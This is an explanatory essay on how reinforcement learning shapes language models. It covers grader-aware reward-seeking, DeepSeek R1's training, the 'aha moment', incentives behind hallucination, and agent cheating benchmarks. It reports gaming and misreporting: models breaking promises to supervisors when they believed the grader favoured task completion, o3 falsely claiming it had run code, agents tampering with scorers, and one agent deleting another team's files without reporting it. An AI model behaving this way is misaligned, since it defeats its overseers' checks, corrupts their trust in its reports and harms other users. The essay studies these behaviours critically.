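Evidence about *graders* is closer to the question. A grader is any program that scores a model's work, such as an answer checker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that in some coding tasks the model internally represented the fact that something would grade it, usually without writing so, and that this became more common over training. When researchers suppressed the representation, the model did less of certain things that seemed to raise its scores, such as announcing that it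 was following instructions, and its reward fell. Most of the time the model's internal activity seemed only to register that a grader existed, and Anthropic found little of this awareness in ordinary use. The main tool translates a network's internal activity into English and sometimes produces false details, so Anthropic checked it against a second method. Anthropic ran these analyses on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

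The most direct test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The researchers measured this by changing those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then asked both copies to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and gave them a task that was impossible without it.

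Write $R$ for the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants the task done}) - R(\text{grader wants honesty})$$

The models were snapshots from OpenAI's training of o3, before any safety training. The gap was 40% − 24% = 16 points for a snapshot from early in the reinforcement learning and 87% − 9% = 78 points for a late one. If the documents had only made certain words more prominent, both snapshots should have shifted by similar amounts. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time.

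This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks will score well, even against its developers' wishes. It is weaker evidence about what the model wants. The researchers' definition covers models that value high scores for their own sake and models that seek them for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives that don't aim at reward itself are about as plausible and carry different risks. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning rejects the conclusion that the model was "just" after reward and says instead that "we can't tell what it is".

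Reward hacking isn't proof of reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip. The model could do this out of habit, without representing a grader, and the boat may have circled its lagoon in much the same way.

### Everyday words

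| Phrase | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "AlphaGo was trying to win" | Harmless | Its search chose moves by their estimated chance of winning |
| "The boat learned to score by going in circles" | Harmless | It describes the behavior and the reward |
| "The agent found a loophole" | Harmless if the report explains who left it | Otherwise it suggests that the agent knew what the designers meant |
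| "The bots invented a secret language" | Misleads | Their wording drifted because the reward ignored English, and nobody was keeping secrets |
| "The drone wanted to kill more targets" | Misleads | No drone, simulated or real, did this |
| "The model craves reward" | Misleads | Researchers have measured how beliefs about a grader change behavior, and craving is a claim about feeling |

"Wants" is harder to judge, because its accuracy depends on what readers take it to mean. Readers will predict AlphaGo's play correctly if they take "AlphaGo wants to win" to mean that it will look for the move with the best odds, even in a position it has never seen. But there is no evidence that the program would mind losing or being switched off halfway through a game.

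## Did reasoning models teach themselves to reason?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests and rattled the stock market. DeepSeek's researchers had also built a related model, R1-Zero, by a simpler method, and they correctly reported that it had needed no human-written examples of reasoning. But many news reports applied this claim to R1, which had learned from examples that people had edited, and some gave the impression that no people had been involved at all.

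### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that both models were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only been pretrained. Its training data was 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books.

DeepSeek then gave it questions with known answers. The supplement to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 17,000 from programming contests and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it considered them too hard to check. DeepSeek used a fixed template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A checker compared each final answer with the known one,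 or ran the code on test cases. Correct attempts earned one reward, and attempts that followed the template earned another of equal weight. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

To turn the rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used a version of the policy-gradient rule called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

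$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the 16 rewards vary. $A_i$ replaces $R-b$ in the plain rule. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

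After 10,400 rounds of this, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students. The average human contestant scores about 38%.

### Fifteen guesses

If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. (The reward for layout may still differ between attempts, but it teaches only layout.) Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, using 15 guesses as the example. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

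$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in 15 | At least one in 16, DeepSeek's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 14% | 15% |
| 5% | 54% | 56% |
| 20% | 96% | 97% |

Training produces a correct solution to reinforce about once in every seven passes over a problem that the base model solves one time in a hundred, and almost never for a problem it solves one time in ten thousand.

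AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produced useful rewards. A language model with random parameters would write gibberish, and none of its 16 attempts at an algebra problem would solve it. Without pretraining, R1-Zero would practically never have received its first useful reward.

The base model's 15.6% average can mislead, because training depends on how many problems the model solves on some attempts but not others. If it had a 15.6% chance on every problem, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed 93% of the time. But a model that always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the others would have the same average, and training would have nothing to reinforce on the problems it failed.

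DeepSeek's failures are consistent with this. The supplement reports that the team first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These made no real progress on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method started to work with models of 32 billion parameters and more. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, though, because a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, did improve. It was built for mathematics, which probably raised its chance of an early success.

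Science News explained all this better than most outlets, but wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 Base "in the traditional supervised manner". That describes DeepSeek-V3, the chatbot built on the same base. R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage, which was the point of the experiment.

### Where people's work came in

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed Chinese and English in a single answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

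1. **Worked examples.** The team collected correct solutions by R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model imitated the annotators to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The base model then learned from thousands of these examples by supervised learning.
2. **Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
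3. **More supervised learning.** Of about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 were reasoning samples, mostly correct solutions that the model from stage 2 had produced. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. **Reinforcement learning with preferences.** Rewards for helpful and harmless answers joined the rewards for right ones.

In the last stage, DeepSeek relied mostly on another program to judge helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 of those comparisons.

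| What people supplied | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the pretraining text, including a great deal of mathematics and code | Yes | Yes |
| Questions, known answers and many of the tests for code | Yes | Yes |
| The rules of the answer checker and the required layout | Yes | Yes |
| Settings, such as the number of attempts and the maximum length | Yes | Yes |
| Rewritten worked examples, and checks on the machine-made ones | No | Yes |
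| Checks on the reasoning attached to general questions | No | Yes |
| The decision to reward answers in one language | No | Yes |
| Safety guidelines behind the labels on 106,000 responses | No | Yes |

Most of the entries that apply only to R1 did little for its mathematics. Just after learning from the worked examples, the model solved 59.0% of the AIME problems, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised the finished R1's score to 79.8%. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, still below R1-Zero's 88.1%. Programming improved more, and the biggest gains were in following instructions and writing answers that readers like. So DeepSeek had good reason to think that R1's skill at mathematics didn't come from the annotators.

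DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data." The team did not deliberately use machine-written text in pretraining, but the web pages included many answers by OpenAI's models. To test whether R1-Zero's method depended on such material, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for its makers' instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math. This is decent evidence that the method doesn't need text copied from earlier reasoning models. It doesn't rule out learning from people, since textbooks and forums are full of worked solutions that people wrote.

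### From "human-labeled" to "no humans required"

Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that pure reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning, "obviating the need for human-labeled reasoning trajectories". This claim covers only one kind of human input, step-by-step solutions for the model to copy, and the evidence for it comes from R1-Zero.

*Nature*'s press office kept most of this when the journal published the paper in September 2025. Its release, which Nature Asia's *人工知能:DeepSeek-R1 AIモデルの背後にある科学* (2025) carries in Japanese and English, described the method as "reducing the amount of human input", mentioned a stage of training under human supervision, and explained that R1 "is shown good examples of problem solving". But it also stated that the model uses reinforcement learning "instead of human examples". The statement about being shown examples has a basis in R1, and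 the other has a basis in R1-Zero. The release did not distinguish the two models, so a reporter could have repeated either statement.

The simpler claim spread. Lifeboat Foundation's *The AI model that teaches itself to think through problems*, a news item on the site of an American nonprofit, continues its headline with "no humans required" and reports that DeepSeek had taught "their R1 model to reason on its own without human input". It broadens the abstract's "human-labeled reasoning" to "human input" of any kind, and it changes the subject to R1, the model that did learn from edited examples.

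iHLS, a security technology site that credits some of its account to the news site TechXplore, was more careful. It wrote that R1 had learned by trial and error instead of from "countless examples", with feedback only on the final answer. That is close to right for R1-Zero and wrong for R1, whose 800,000 supervised samples are fairly countless. Vision IAS's *How the DeepSeek-R1 AI model was taught to teach itself to reason* (2025) carried the idea to a different audience. Vision IAS coaches candidates for India's civil service exams, and its summary of a newspaper explainer told them that the method taught reasoning "without human examples". Its title, "taught to teach itself", is oddly the most accurate short phrase in the whole chain.

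An accurate account was available in *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which described the worked examples and the hired annotators. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, said that DeepSeek had rewarded the model for right answers "rather than teaching it to follow human-selected reasoning examples". It, too, left out R1's edited examples, but it limited its claim to reasoning examples and added that the base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was on the web.

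### The "aha moment"

The most quoted passage in the paper comes from R1-Zero partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues say this was an aha moment for them too, and link it to a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training.

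In IBM's *DeepSeek's reasoning AI shows power of small models, efficiently trained*, the doctoral student Yihua Zhang described the "aha moment" as the point where a model "steps back, spots mistakes and corrects itself". The printed example that became famous doesn't show the model correcting a mistake. The algebra before the phrase "aha moment" is correct, and afterwards the model goes back to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The researchers cut some lines from the middle, so there may have been a mistake that readers can't see.

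A change DeepSeek made during training may also help explain the timing. According to the supplement, "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and the team attributes a jump in length and accuracy to this change. The supplement's counts of the word are not adjusted for length, so longer answers alone would raise them. The change is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

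Other researchers soon checked whether the phrases were new. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems with no reinforcement learning. The model already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its answers with more reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers may lengthen because of how training penalizes mistakes. The usual form of GRPO divides each attempt's update by its length, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing. The formula in DeepSeek's paper doesn't show this division, so the division may not explain R1-Zero's longer answers. Even so, longer answers alone are weak evidence of deeper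 thought.

The studies don't all agree about how the behavior develops. In *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common, with no sudden jump. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and clear backtracking later, and interprets this as a sign that the model learned to verify its own work. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), which studied models that answer questions about images, one model trained with reinforcement learning used "aha"-like phrases about twice as often as the model it was trained from. Its answers containing these phrases were correct 18.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the original model. Models may well use these phrases more on hard problems, so the comparison doesn't show that reflection hurts accuracy, but it does show that counting the phrases is a poor way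 to measure progress.

The most thorough tracing was *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), which followed the word "wait" through the training histories of openly published models. In 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that didn't use the word, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

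By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from reasoning text by supervised learning began using "wait." Where a base model already used the word, training with published reinforcement learning recipes made it more frequent. In one such model, the rate rose from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand tokens, including remarks like "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The researchers can identify the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not which documents it came from. Given these results and Liu and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the most likely explanation for R1-Zero is that its base model learned "wait" from human writing and reinforcement learning made it use the word more often.

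The word can also carry some information about whether the reasoning is sound. Kou and colleagues gave a model the opening steps of a solution, once correct and once with a single planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it soon wrote "wait", "hmm" or something similar. After reinforcement learning, one model's use of these words distinguished flawed openings from correct ones better than before. The model also wrote them more often in general, including after correct openings.

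### New ability or better odds?

Kambhampati said that training moves a right answer from somewhere among a model's 15 most likely guesses to the top. If that is all training does, "learned to reason" is too strong a headline, and "became much more reliable" would be better.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, is the best-known case for this view. They gave models many tries at each problem and checked whether any succeeded. They conclude that the base model can already produce the reasoning paths used by models trained with reinforcement learning, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during this training.

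If a base model solves a problem on 5% of its tries and the trained model solves it on 80%, training looks like a huge improvement when each model gets one try. But given 100 tries, the base model will succeed at least once 99.4% of the time, so by that measure it could already solve the problem before training. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the dispute is about which one should define "ability". With many tries, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A fair test therefore has to check the reasoning behind the rare successes.

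Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, can add new reasoning patterns, and DeepSeek's results partly support them. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that learned from R1's solutions reached 72.6%. DeepSeek's own conclusion also leans this way. Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that reinforcement learning unlocks it, so by their account the model did not teach itself from nothing.

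But the base model's success rate on a problem doesn't have to be a permanent ceiling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, which usually means working up from easier problems to harder ones. This might work because, if practice on easier problems lifts the chance of solving a hard one from 0.01% to 1%, the same 16 attempts earn rewards for the hard one about a hundred times as often. Yue and colleagues also limited their finding to *current* methods, meaning those of early 2025. Reporting it as a limit on what reinforcement learning can ever do would repeat the old mistake about backgammon and Go.

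### What the visible reasoning is

Each token that a reasoning model writes before its answer keeps almost no trace of the calculation that produced it, even though the text looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. To choose a token, R1 runs a calculation that involves about 37 billion of its parameters, and the output may be the word "wait".

The text does matter, because the network reads what it has written before choosing the next token, so the text works more like scratch paper than a transcript. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that usually answers without long intermediate steps, gives some idea of how much this helps. Taking the most common answer from 64 separate tries raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% on a single try. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but successive steps can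 build on one another, unlike separate tries.

R1-Zero's training didn't reward tidy or complete reasoning. When an attempt succeeded, its detours became more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. Kambhampati told Science News that it is strange to train on outcomes alone "and delude yourself that it learned something about the process". This goes a little too far, because useful steps should gain probability relative to useless ones over millions of attempts, as good moves do over many games. But the reward doesn't favor an accurate description of the calculation, and a harmless detour can survive indefinitely.

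Direct tests of whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation have had mixed results. Studies reviewed by Kou and colleagues found that many written steps contribute little to the answer, that checks written after the answer mostly confirm it, and that blocking words like "wait" does little harm to the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning. Another study found that changes of direction in the text tend to coincide with shifts in the network's internal estimate of the answer. So the text can be a useful clue to the computation, but it is not a full account of it.

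Most coverage missed a further reason for caution about R1. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but DeepSeek's annotators and instructions shaped R1 to write "I", in short, friendly paragraphs, to make it more engaging for users. The "aha moment" is in the main paper, but on page 12 of the supplement DeepSeek warns that R1's style may win "unwarranted trust" and that its vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", not humanlike intelligence. Scientific American reported that reviewers had pressed the team to tone down its humanlike descriptions of the model.

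## Do models rewarded for right answers care about being right?

News outlets were describing reasoning models as checking their own work before R1 came out. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Skips o2 and Debuts New o3 ‘Reasoning’ Model* said such models are "supposed to fact-check themselves" and advised caution wherever accuracy mattered. Other outlets stated this as fact. Digital Trends wrote that the o3 models "will internally fact-check their responses", and TechRadar's *12 Days of OpenAI ends with a new model* said that hidden reasoning "lets the model fact-check itself before responding".

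A newspaper's fact-checker compares a claim with an outside source, but a reasoning model without a search tool can only check a claim using the network that produced it. This can still work for arithmetic, because redoing a sum may expose a mistake. But if the network never learned the year a sculptor received a commission, writing more text can't recover it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 could search the web while it reasoned, and when it did, it could check claims against outside sources.

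The phrase "fact-checks itself" also blurs three separate claims:

- The answer checker rewards correct final answers.
- The model's behavior tracks truth in general, so that it is accurate beyond its training questions and less confident when it is likely to be wrong.
- The model has truth as a goal, and would give the true answer even if a false one scored higher.

R1's answer checker did reward correct answers, but that doesn't establish either of the broader claims. The checker compares an answer with a key, so if the key contains a mistake, training makes the mistaken answer more likely. The checker also doesn't measure how sure the model sounded or whether it described its own work accurately. As for goals, the experiment on snapshots of o3 described earlier found that late in training the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded.

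### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, compares language models to students facing a hard exam. (A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact.) Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a date at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point. If it writes "I don't know", it gets nothing. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses ends up with a higher score than one that admits it doesn't know.

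The same thing happens during training. Under DeepSeek's rule for R1, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Suppose it doesn't know the answer. It guesses in 12 attempts, two of which happen to be right, and writes "I don't know" in the other four. The table gives each attempt's $A_i$, which is positive when training makes that attempt more likely.

| | Attempts | A wrong answer costs nothing | A wrong answer costs one point |
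|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 2 | +2.65 each | +2.12 each |
| Wrong guess | 10 | −0.38 each | −0.71 each |
| "I don't know" | 4 | −0.38 each | +0.71 each |
| All 12 guesses together | 12 | +1.5 | −2.8 |

When wrong answers cost nothing, the checker treats "I don't know" exactly like a wrong guess, and guessing as a whole gains ground even though five guesses out of six failed. A one-point penalty reverses this. (The example illustrates the rule. DeepSeek didn't publish how often R1 declined to answer in training.)

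More generally, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and a blank earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=0$, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With $k=1$ it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $k=9$ only if it is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions. They mainly criticize the benchmarks that companies compete on, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance. They also trace some errors to pretraining, since a model has little to learn from when a fact appears only once in the training text.

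### The o3 figures

OpenAI's results for o3 fit this account rather well. In the system card for the April 2025 release (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests), OpenAI gave scores for PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 gave false answers to 33% of them and o1 to 16%. Taking all the figures as shares of the whole question set, the results were:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
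|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% |
| False | 16% | 33% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% |
| Score if a false answer costs nothing | 47 | 59 |
| Score if a false answer costs one point | 31 | 26 |

o3 got more questions right than its predecessor, perhaps from greater knowledge, and was much less likely to leave a question unanswered. It is clearly the better model on a test without penalties, but slightly worse when a wrong answer loses a point.

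Coverage was better in April 2025 than in December 2024. TechSpot explained that new generations of models had usually made fewer things up, but that o3 and the smaller o4-mini had broken the trend. BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why* reported that o3 was more accurate as well as more prone to error, which many summaries would have left out. But its headline went too far, because although OpenAI had said that more research was needed, it had also observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones.

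These figures describe models from 2025, and anyone who quotes them today as the error rate of "reasoning models" is badly out of date.

### Code that never ran

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 in 2025 without giving it any way to run code. According to Candid.Technology, the lab found that o3 often told users it had run Python code, then defended the claim when they questioned it. Once, it said it had done the calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over.

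A reward for final answers might leave such behavior alone, because the checker gives full marks for a right number whatever the model says about where it came from. Transluce suggested another cause. OpenAI's system discarded the model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, the model had no record to consult. Pretraining text has many examples of people explaining how they got a number, and "I ran a script" is a very common explanation. These are hypotheses, and Transluce couldn't inspect OpenAI's training to test them.

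OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often a model working on coding tasks falsely reports that it completed an action, ran a check, or had access to a tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this at four times Astra's rate. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a question that called for a web search and disabled the search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unmentioned. OpenAI picked tasks likely to provoke false reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage them, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The comparison is still informative because both models took the same tests.

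### Sure and wrong

A model can be useful despite many errors if it signals which answers are doubtful. Researchers call a model *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

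ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 45 right, or 75%. It might give another 40 at 60% confidence and get 20 right, or 50%. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 10 = 13$ points.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on five sets of questions, asking for a confidence figure with each answer. The models often gave confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Giving them more room to reason made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong. The phrase "takes time to fact-check itself" would lead a reader to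 expect nearly the opposite.

In one of the study's examples, the model had to say when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned that the two were contemporaries in the early 1960s, worked from Serra's age and settled on 1961, with a stated confidence of 75%. The right year is 1969. Each step made the guess look better supported, although the model never had the fact it needed.

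The researchers then fed the reasoning back to a model with an instruction to find its flaws. On the Serra question, confidence dropped to 20%. Across the whole study, this second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So some models can usefully check their reasoning when asked, and what reporters described in 2024 was possible.

Easy tests can hide overconfidence. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer looks perfectly calibrated on questions it gets right nine times out of ten, but is overconfident by 40 percentage points on questions it gets right half the time.

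A developer can reward honest confidence directly. Suppose a model states confidence $c$ and loses $(c-z)^2$ points, where $z$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If its real chance of being right is 30%, it loses 0.21 points on average by saying 30%, which is the smallest possible average loss, and 0.57 by saying 90%. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. The reward in R1's training isn't one, because it doesn't depend on confidence.

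### How far the error rates have fallen

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. The company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones on its 6,000 difficult questions. The highest-scoring models were only a little above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

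Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. That is a large improvement in about a year, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy during that time. The model gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about $79 - 67 = 12\%$ wrong and leaves the remaining 9% blank or incomplete.

The page also lists a "hallucination rate", and a careless report could do a lot of damage with it. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the responses that weren't correct. For Claude Fable 5.2 that comes to roughly

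$$\frac{12}{100-79} = \frac{12}{21} \approx 57\%$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A model can have a rate of 57% while answering only about one question in eight wrongly, so the headline "AI model hallucinates 57% of the time" would be false. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. (In the first edition it was Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which the announcement gives as both 26% and 28%.) But a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines many questions, is third in the current list at 8%. The rate and the accuracy are therefore hard to interpret separately.

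OpenAI uses "hallucination" in yet another way. The table in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gives Astra 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This appears to be the test that the announcement describes as counting inaccurate statements about the model's own abilities, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on subjects like history or medicine. For facts in general, the system card reports "substantially fewer factual errors" on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake.

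The gains on problems with checkable answers are just as real. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, Astra scored 97.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. A reward for right answers should produce this kind of accuracy whether or not the model values truth.

Models can also learn to decline. In a post on the Kalai paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty as a core training objective for that model, including not guessing when confidence is low.

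### Cheating on the task

A model working as an agent, writing code or managing files over many steps, can pass the check without doing the job, much as a model answering a question can guess correctly. This is reward hacking, like the boat that circled the lagoon, and it also makes tests of ability unreliable. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of agents taking evaluations and found that some had solved tasks with information they weren't supposed to have, which a score alone wouldn't reveal. Kambhampati told Science News that laypeople tend to assume a model with the correct answer must have followed the right process.

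Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the widest comparison so far, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

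| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the two OpenAI models is too small to mean much, but the top and bottom of the table are very far apart. Three of the models come from one company. All of these developers train with reinforcement learning, so the method alone can't explain why one agent cheats in most runs and another almost never does. What the developers reward and penalize must matter a great deal, along with other choices that the tracker can't separate.

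Faisal's account is mostly careful, but it says that Astra gamed the system "in just 0.8% of scenarios". The figure is a percentage of runs. There were only 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of them would be a fifth of one scenario. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, writes of "complex tasks" in the headline where Gray Swan has "ordinary" ones, and asks in the summary line whether this is the end of reward hacking.

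In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and let them see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, about the same as with an empty record. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

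The instruction may have raised these numbers, since an agent could read "work passing the visible tests is accepted" as a definition of the job. But people often give AI agents instructions like that. A low score on Gray Swan's tracker, where an agent works through a set scenario, doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well in a team where others are already cutting corners.

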